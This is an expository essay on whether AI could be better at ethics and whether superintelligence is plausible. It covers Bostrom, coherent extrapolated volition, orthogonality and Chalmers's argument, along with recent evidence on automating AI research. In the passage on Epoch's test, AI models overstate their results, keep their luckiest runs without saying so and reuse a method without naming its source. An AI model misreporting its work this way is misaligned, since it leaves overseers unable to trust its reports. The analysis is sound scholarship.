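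In a field study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed the use of such a system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there already photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. The system could give a result within minutes. But of the 1,838 images that nurses put through it in the first six months, it rejected 393, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and the nurses had long queues of patients to photograph. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

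Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but the accuracy figure then covers only the patients whose photographs were graded. If 21 of every 100 patients with retinopathy had no usable image, a system with 87% sensitivity would detect the disease in about 69 of the 100. The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Some nurses found this frustrating because they could see nothing wrong in the rejected photographs.

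## 2003 to 2018: proposals to let a superintelligence settle moral questions

Surgeons could check a diagnosis of appendicitis by operating. Nobody can check a moral judgement that way, but Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a superintelligence could still be better at ethics than people are. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some ethical questions have correct answers that one can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence.
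2. A superintelligence would reason and weigh evidence better than any human.
3. It could therefore answer those questions more accurately than any human.

Bostrom stated the first premise only as a condition ("to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit") and did not estimate that extent. The second premise follows from the definition of superintelligence.

He thought people could then hand many moral and political questions to the machine. If they did not know how to evaluate an outcome, they could ask the machine to estimate how they would have judged it after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence.

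Philosophers had used a similar idea long before. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) quote a 1956 critic who was "quite certain" that no such observer exists. A superintelligence would come closer than any human to the observer's knowledge and consistency, though it would hardly be a normal person in other respects. Bostrom's 2003 paper does not cite Firth, but his 2014 book notes that a later proposal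 of this kind resembles ideal observer theories.

### One bed and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who will die without it. With treatment, patient A has an 80% chance of living 5 more years, and patient B has a 40% chance of living 30 more. A rule that favors the patient most likely to survive gives the bed to A. Another rule multiplies each patient's chance of survival by the years they would gain, and favors the patient with the most expected years. It gives the bed to B, who would gain 0.4 × 30 = 12 expected years, compared with 0.8 × 5 = 4 for A.

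A superintelligence could estimate all four numbers more accurately. If it found that B's chance is really 50%, the two rules would still disagree. With the other numbers unchanged, the rules disagree whenever B's chance is between 13.3%, where B's expected years fall to 4, and 80%. Below that range both rules favour A, and above it both favour B. A better forecast can therefore end the dispute in some cases, but it would not show which rule is right.

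Even a machine that knew for certain whether each patient would survive with treatment would leave part of the problem unsolved. If the patients' chances of survival are independent, only A would survive in 48% of cases, only B in 8%, and neither in 12%. The two rules do not conflict in any of these. In the other 32%, either patient would survive if treated, so the first rule produces a tie. Someone then has to decide whether B's 30 years outweigh A's 5, or whether both patients have an equal claim and the hospital should toss a coin.

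### Whether the choice has a correct answer

Forecasting survival is a matter of reasoning and evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of choosing the rule, because they disagree about what moral claims are.

Moral realists believe that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, so they accept that questions like the one about the bed can have correct answers. But they need not accept the rest of Bostrom's first premise. A realist might think that people perceive moral truths through trained feeling rather than reasoning, in which case a better reasoner would not necessarily perceive them better.

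Constructivists take moral truths to be whatever people would agree on under a suitable procedure. John Rawls, for example, asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Someone who knew only that they were equally likely to be A or B would have a 40% chance of surviving and 2 expected years under the first rule, and a 20% chance and 6 expected years under the second. Constructivists can easily accept both of Bostrom's premises, because working out what people would choose is a reasoning task. But they still have to specify the procedure, including how much the choosers care about surviving at all compared with living long, and the argument does not specify it for them.

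Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or culture. They accept the first premise once someone has named the standard. A machine could then work out more accurately than a hospital's own ethicists what the hospital's principles imply about the bed, but it could not show that those principles were better than another hospital's.

Expressivists reject the first premise in its plain form. They think "B should have the bed" expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact, so the machine has no moral fact to be more accurate about. Some expressivists allow people to call moral claims true, but they think someone who calls the machine's moral judgements more accurate is mainly endorsing its attitudes. Expressivists can still welcome the machine's help in finding factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

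All four groups can accept the second premise. The argument works well for constructivists and most realists, to a limited extent for relativists, and hardly at all for expressivists. Most proposals that built on the argument were designed not to depend on any one of these views.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want under better conditions. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. Because the diamond is actually in box B, Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B even though he decided on box A.

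Yudkowsky extended this to everyone alive. The machine would use a model of each person's mind, perhaps even a complete readout of the brain, and its own knowledge of the world. It would then predict what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act only where the predicted wishes agreed. Unlike in a vote, the strength and consistency of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

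The proposal avoids the problem with scoring a machine by its agreement with the public. In a slave-owning society, the machine would work out what the slave owners would think if they knew more and were the people they wanted to be. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, turns the same idea into a theory of what "right" means, much as Firth did with his observer.

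One way it could fail is that the predicted wishes might not agree. If some people still favoured A after a thousand years of reflection while others favoured B, the machine would have no answer about the bed. Yudkowsky wanted it to stop or consult a programmer when the predictions became too chaotic, which is safe but would not help the doctor decide.

The result also depends on how the programmers define extrapolation. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable definitions might lead to different stable results. He hoped to reduce the programmers' influence by letting extrapolated humanity rewrite the procedure, but they would still choose the initial version. Learning may also give people new wishes instead of revealing the ones they already have. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist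 who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. It is not obvious that the hunter-gatherer "really" wanted what the computer scientist wants.

Checking the result would be hard too. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and either approve it or stop the machine. But he pointed out that a person from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would be horrified by much of it, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If the judge were horrified, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was moral progress or a terrible mistake. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the plan in its title only to builders who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue complicated goals.

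### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered a more direct instruction, to do whatever is morally right. The programmers would not have to say what is morally right. Bostrom suggested that a machine with a good grasp of ordinary language could work out what people mean by "morally right" and then find out which acts fit. If it discovered there were no suitable moral truths, it would follow humanity's extrapolated volition instead, or shut itself down.

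This option takes moral realism seriously, and its main danger is that the machine might find the correct moral theory and act on it. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) discusses Bostrom's example, in which the correct theory requires us to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might then convert the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to generate pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

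Bostrom's second option, moral permissibility, is less demanding. The machine would first rule out every morally wrong act and then choose among the rest according to humanity's extrapolated volition. If it were permissible for the hospital to treat either patient, the machine would choose between them on that basis. But this protects people only if more than one act is permissible. Under the pleasure theory in Bostrom's example, an act is permissible only when no alternative would do better, so the machine would still have to make hedonium.

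Bostrom would have preferred to keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and give up the other hundred billion galaxies. He thought this was consistent with giving morality great weight, since it would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the possible good. Häggström shared the preference but disagreed that it was consistent. He argued that only the Milky Way matters to the comparison, because what happens in the other galaxies is the same either way. Reserving it might mean that 10²⁴ beings live there instead of 10⁴⁵ happier ones, which on the theory in question would be a far greater wrong than any in history. Someone who makes this choice has therefore decided not to obey the correct moral theory when it demands too much. That decision is understandable, but it removes much of the reason for asking the machine to find the theory.

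### The artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu made a more modest proposal, an artificial moral advisor that recommends what to do but leaves the decision to the user. This program does not need to be superintelligent. Its inputs are the user's own moral principles and the facts of the situation. Someone who cares about animal welfare could ask it which restaurant to choose, and it would check how the restaurants obtain their meat. If users could not state their principles, the program would work out a set of rules from their answers to questions about sample cases. It could also rank several options by how well they fit the user's principles.

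Like Firth's ideal observer, the advisor would be consistent and dispassionate, and it would favour nobody unless the user told it to. But its verdict would depend on the user, whereas Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict. A doctor who had told the advisor to save the patient with the best chance would hear "A", and one who had told it to maximise expected years would hear "B". The advisor could stop either doctor from applying their rule carelessly or favouring a patient who resembled a relative.

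One objection is that a psychopath could use the program too. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that a panel of moral experts should build in "moral filters", which might, for instance, prevent it from recommending killing or theft. They accept that the program would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified. Such cases may be more common in intensive care, where doctors decide when to turn off a ventilator and people disagree about whether that is killing. The filters also bring back the question of whose morality the program should follow, though only for a few basic rules.

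Another objection is that emotions are essential to moral judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that emotions mostly serve as a quick substitute for calculation and a way of noticing morally relevant facts, and that a program could do both with less bias. They concede that a program could not replace the feeling of approval that, on some theories, a person needs to endorse a moral view.

The program would sometimes give advice that its user found absurd. For example, it might advise a strict utilitarian to give away half her income. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as useful, because she would have to revise either her principles or her judgement of the case. But the conflict does not show which she should revise, and she would be judging the advice by the same principles that produced it.

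In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg developed a related method for deciding who should receive a donated kidney. It combines a top-down approach, which starts from moral principles, with a bottom-up one, which learns from people's judgements. The method is meant to reduce errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. That could make decisions fairer, but two people who are well informed, clear-headed and unbiased could still disagree about A and B.

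### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A machine that knew the right answer might not act on it, or even report it truthfully. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligence's final goal could be to cure patients or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

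Bostrom's thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, but it does not depend on that view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a stronger desire could override them. A brilliant planner might also lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully.

Some moral realists could reply that a superintelligence would have to be good. Dung sets out this argument, which he credits to Häggström, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* It has three premises: there are objective moral truths, an intelligent enough mind can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. The last premise is called moral internalism. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what was right and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics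 leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

Dung's answer depends on what internalism means. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to follow them. Internalists can agree that such a person might exist, and deny only that he sincerely judges that he ought to act on them. Likewise, if a machine declared that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgement, but that conclusion would not make the machine any less dangerous. The reply seems right to me to the extent that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, though a realist could still defend a stronger claim about how understanding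 changes a mind.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that humans can reflect on their goals and change them for moral reasons, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. They think Bostrom's thesis is plausible only for a narrower, purely instrumental kind of intelligence. Dung accepts that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals but doubts that it would want to change them. If it wanted only paperclips, adopting a different goal would usually mean fewer paperclips.

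Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tried to show how a superintelligence might become moral. Even the goal "make paperclips" is too vague to program completely, because it does not settle whether a clip too small to hold paper counts. The machine would have to work out such details by making its goals and beliefs fit together. Because software can be copied and altered, it would find no sharp boundary between itself and its successors, or between its own goals and those of its designers. It might end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen considers close to ethical reasoning. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. The argument would not apply to a machine with a simple, precisely defined goal. The philosopher Allan Gibbard also pointed out that someone could consistently aim to cause as much suffering as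 possible.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another forum post, points out that the orthogonality thesis does not show that bad goals are likely. Training methods provide some separate evidence. Dung notes that programmers can train a system to pursue almost any score, and that game-playing programs have learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of playing properly, without their skill correcting the goal. It is uncertain how far this carries over to a system with much broader abilities.

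Bostrom had raised a similar concern in 2003. He expected the designers to choose the machine's original motives and warned that they might make it serve only themselves. A hospital that asked the machine about the two patients would therefore need evidence that it was honest as well as capable.

### Taking a moral judgement on trust

Suppose the machine is honest and better at ethics than any doctor. It recommends B, and the doctor agrees without understanding why. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means accepting a moral judgement because of who or what gave it, without understanding the reasons for it.

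In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argued that something is wrong with deferring to an adviser on a moral question, even when the adviser is right. Her example is Eleanor, who accepts that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend has told her so. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone else or apply the reason to a new case. Hills thought acting well requires acting for the reasons that make the act right, which Eleanor cannot do. A doctor who defers to a machine about patients A and B would be no better prepared for the next two patients, and could tell A's family only that the machine had chosen someone else.

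In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath noted that deferring to others about morality seems much odder than deferring about chemistry, which is hard to explain if there are moral facts, as realists believe. Part of the explanation may be that moral experts are difficult to identify, a problem she developed in a 2011 paper. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's record by looking outside, but we can check a moral adviser's record mostly against our own moral judgements, so an adviser wiser than we are would be marked down for disagreeing with us.

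Other philosophers have defended deference. Paulina Sliwa (2012) pointed out that people ask friends for moral advice all the time, often because they know they are biased, and nobody finds this strange. David Enoch (2014) argued that ignoring an adviser we have good reason to think is more likely to be right exposes other people to a greater risk of injustice. A doctor who did this would make her patients bear that risk so that she could think for herself. I find this argument convincing when there is good evidence that the adviser is reliable. The problem McGrath raised is that such evidence is hard to get, and researchers began to run experiments on AI moral advice only later.

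A superintelligence might avoid this difficulty by explaining its reasons, since a doctor who understood them would no longer be deferring. But some of its reasons might be beyond any human, just as Vinge thought human insights were beyond a dog. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. He suggested that a very distant wish should have some power to stop an action but much less power to start one, although later in the same essay he removed this rule from the machine's initial design. A doctor could similarly let an unexplained objection delay her but refuse to follow an unexplained instruction. This policy fails when two dying patients need the same bed, because an objection to treating one is in effect an instruction to treat the other.

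## 2010 to 2026: the arguments over whether superintelligence is plausible

How a superintelligence should treat two dying patients matters much less if nobody can build one. Good's argument that someone could was only a few sentences long. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split it into separate premises so that critics could point to the one they rejected.

He used three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is what he meant by superintelligence. The premises are:

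1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Examples could include a nuclear war, a government ban, or a generation of machines with no motivation to build successors. Not knowing how to build the next machine is not a defeater. If it were, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

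### The three premises

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that engineers will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would behave like a person. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could answer that evolution needed a lot of luck or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers also defined intelligence by behaviour, which sets aside the objection that a machine might act intelligently without understanding anything. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but researchers already disagree about whether it has arrived.

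The second premise depends on how people create the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, since a more accurate emulation is just a closer copy of the same person. Machine learning seems extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. To reject the premise, a critic would have to believe that people are near the upper limit of intelligence, or that they can build minds as intelligent as their own but no more intelligent. Neither seems likely, and game-playing programs kept improving after they surpassed the best human players.

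The third premise is much harder to defend. It relies on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. If each machine can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. Chalmers also considered a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off at only about 21% above that of the original designers, however many generations followed.

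His evidence against shrinking gains was that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was relatively small. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one example, from a time when the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and yet far worse at designing computers. Both points seem correct, and they leave the third premise with little historical support, though they do not show that it is false.

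### Possible and fast

Without the time limits, the three premises support only the claim that superintelligence will exist eventually. Chalmers also thought it would arrive fast, because machines beyond human level would probably run on much faster hardware than the brain. Thorstad's criticism is almost entirely about speed, and he does not argue that superintelligence is physically impossible.

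A simple growth equation shows how far apart the two claims are:

dI/dt = cIᵏ

Here, I is the level of intelligence on some scale, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and c is a constant. The exponent k determines how strongly the current level affects that rate. Suppose I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year, so that intelligence initially rises at 10% a year whatever the value of k.

| k | Years to reach level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 100 |
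|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 | 180 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 46 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.9 |

When k is below 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When k equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which is called hyperbolic growth. With k = 2, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. The total never exceeds 10 years, so the equation gives an infinite value in year 10. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something must slow the process before then.

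The system reaches level 100 in all three rows. If that level counts as superintelligence, superintelligence is possible whatever the value of k, but only the last row looks like an explosion.

Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar model, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. If the machines do the design work themselves, k is 1 when recalcitrance stays constant, above 1 when it falls as they improve, and below 1 when it rises. In one of Bostrom's examples, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

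Rapid growth in the past is weak evidence for any such curve, because many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and forecasters expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

### Intelligence is not one scale

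The equation treats intelligence as a single number, although people and machines can be good at one thing and bad at another. Chalmers replied that the argument needs no single scale, only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can write a program that programs better still. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as skill in science.

This reply saves the argument but narrows its conclusion. Chalmers accepted that greater intelligence might improve calculation much more than wisdom. An explosion in programming ability would therefore not guarantee good diagnosis, still less good moral advice. He added that an AI programmer would not need these other skills itself if it could build something that had them. On this view, a program that knew no medicine could design an excellent diagnostician if it could check which of its designs diagnosed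 patients correctly, but there is no agreed way to check moral advice.

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that problem-solving depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He wrote that a child with a normal brain who grew up without human company could do very little, and that most people with exceptionally high IQs never solve an important problem. He held that most human intelligence is stored outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that civilisation gradually improves these together. A single machine with a better brain would therefore, in his view, be limited by its surroundings.

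Language models have weakened this objection, because they start with a large part of what civilisation has written down, and many copies can work together. But they don't start with knowledge nobody has recorded, or the results of experiments nobody has done. Chollet's argument is therefore a better reason to expect slower progress than to think superintelligence impossible.

### Research gets harder

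Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People catch the slow fish near the surface first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 new drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose figures Thorstad uses, found the same pattern in computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies made up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity with far more staff and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

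Whether progress accelerates depends on how much harder the research gets. Suppose AI does all the work, and each doubling of its ability also doubles the research it can do. If the next doubling needs twice as much research, it will take as long as the last one, and k is 1. If it needs less than twice as much, progress accelerates even though the research has become harder.

The chip figures are surprisingly favourable to an explosion on this test. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while the effort per doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 15% more effort than the last. A research workforce that doubled each time would easily have kept ahead. The drug figures are much less favourable, because productivity fell more than 40-fold while the effectiveness of medicines doubled far fewer than 21 times.

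Thorstad's next objection is that a transistor count does not measure intelligence. Chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction.

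The choice of scale complicates this result. On the chess rating scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had noticed that if his own argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. For forecasting an intelligence explosion, the most relevant measure is probably how much AI research a system can do.

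### Physical bottlenecks

A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If AI made nine-tenths of the work in a research project instantaneous and left the other tenth unchanged, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. Thorstad lists several parts that would be hard to speed up, including mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them for much longer.

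People who expect an explosion often reply that it would not need new hardware, because AI could write better software for the chips that already exist. This avoids the wait for factories, but researchers still need computers to test their ideas. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, there is a formula for this, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

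software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (computing power for research)⁰·⁴⁵

If AI multiplies labour by ten and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10⁰·⁵⁵ ≈ 3.5). Progress becomes ten times as fast only if computing power also rises tenfold.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli also tries to estimate whether software alone could sustain an explosion. He models AI research with fixed computing power and a fixed number of people. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over a growing share of research tasks, and to do more per chip on the tasks it already performs, with both improving fast enough. He finds that the first is probably improving fast enough and the second is on a "knife-edge". An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, but these assume that the model is right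 and that recent trends are a good guide, so the figure is not quite a forecast.

The data behind such estimates are poor, as Ho and Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI have argued. Other researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training AI models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Many innovations help mostly in large training runs, so some of what looked like progress in software may have depended on bigger computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. He thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably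 measure their progress every few months and their computers grow little in that time. He is guessing about how they measure it, and has asked them to publish the data.

### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

These objections all concern speed, but Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) challenged Chalmers's first premise in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagined an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and wants a learning method that will find a program that behaves like a person. The program only has to do noticeably better than chance. They proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no method is guaranteed to find such a program in a feasible amount of time. As the situations become more complex, the time needed grows too quickly for any realistic computer.

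The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. A problem that is intractable in general can be easy in the cases that matter, and human behaviour has a lot of structure that a particular learning method might be well suited to find. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and taking the method's built-in tendencies into account. A superintelligence also need not resemble a human to get better results, just as AlphaZero plays chess better than people without playing like them. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that imitating people will produce an accurate model of the human mind, but it does not rule out superintelligence.

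### DeepMind's four pathways

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could go from human level to superintelligence. Companies could scale up the first AGI with more computing power. Researchers could discover a new kind of AI, which the report calls a paradigm shift. Large numbers of AI agents could work together as a collective. AI could also improve itself recursively, as in Good's argument. All four could happen at once, and an obstacle to one would not necessarily stop the others. For instance, a collective could grow by running more copies of an existing model, even if no one found a better one.

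The report also discusses frictions, obstacles that might slow or stop progress. High-quality training data could run out, though AI may be able to generate its own by acting in simulations and the real world. More advanced models might need so much computing power that it cancels out the gains in efficiency. Tasks that only people can do would slow everything that depends on those tasks. The authors leave open how serious these obstacles are.

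Their estimate of growth multiplies three yearly trends. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round the yearly growth in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware, from 11.25 times down to 10. At 10 times a year, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold in a decade. Small errors in the yearly figure compound, so the rounding alone reduces the ten-year total by a factor of more than three. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as one estimate suggests, the yearly figure before rounding would be 22.5.

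Even with no further growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. This would make present abilities very cheap but would not by itself create new ones. They think ten times the effective compute might bring ten times the capability or only one more small step. In their view, nobody can rule out continued acceleration, but AI might equally reach the natural limits of current methods by the end of the decade.

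### Evidence from AI research

To improve itself, AI has to be able to do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a direct test of this by Epoch AI. The task was to invent a new way to train language models after their initial training on text. For comparison, Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The two AI models in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

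Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement but made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, and their write-ups mostly left this out. A human researcher would therefore have to check all of their work, which removes much of the benefit of automation.

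Newer models, which had probably learned about the human method in training, did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning its source. So the models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying one out. This is a single task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

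Other evidence from the same autumn points to rapid progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the previous year, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

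Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the assessment that Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This assumes that k in the growth equation is above 1. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more computing power for research as its researchers became more productive. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. If he is right, some of the speed-up came from hardware and would be harder to repeat without more hardware.

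These findings are compatible with Epoch's, because an AI that writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers twice as fast even if it cannot complete a project alone. A fully automatic loop of self-improvement needs AI that can complete projects alone, though a loop that still relies partly on humans could go quite fast.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main cause of recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This makes an intelligence explosion on existing hardware more plausible, because faster research could improve AI without larger data centres. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so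 the bottleneck in Greenblatt's formula remains.

He also discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each company should set limits on how capable its models may become and cross each limit only when it can understand and monitor the models well enough. Chalmers would have called a pause at one of these limits a motivational defeater, because the companies would be able to continue but choose not to. In 2010, Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen.

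### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Computers can automatically check some kinds of work, such as the steps of a proof or whether a program passes its tests, so an AI can try thousands of times and learn from each success. Other work, such as deciding which question is worth studying, has no such check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of work. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also expect the pace of change in society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

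The distinction matters for forecasts because, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* from AI as Normal Technology points out, most tests of AI research ability use verifiable tasks. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

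Verifiability is only part of the explanation. Epoch's task had a numerical score that the models could check without limit, and they still failed to find a good method. A score helps only if the AI can come up with something worth trying. If the gap persists, AI should become superhuman in mathematics well before medicine, where results may take years to appear, and probably in ethics last.

### What experts expected

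Expert opinion has moved a long way. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of 123 respondents said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median expert gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of such a machine existing, and a 75% chance within thirty.

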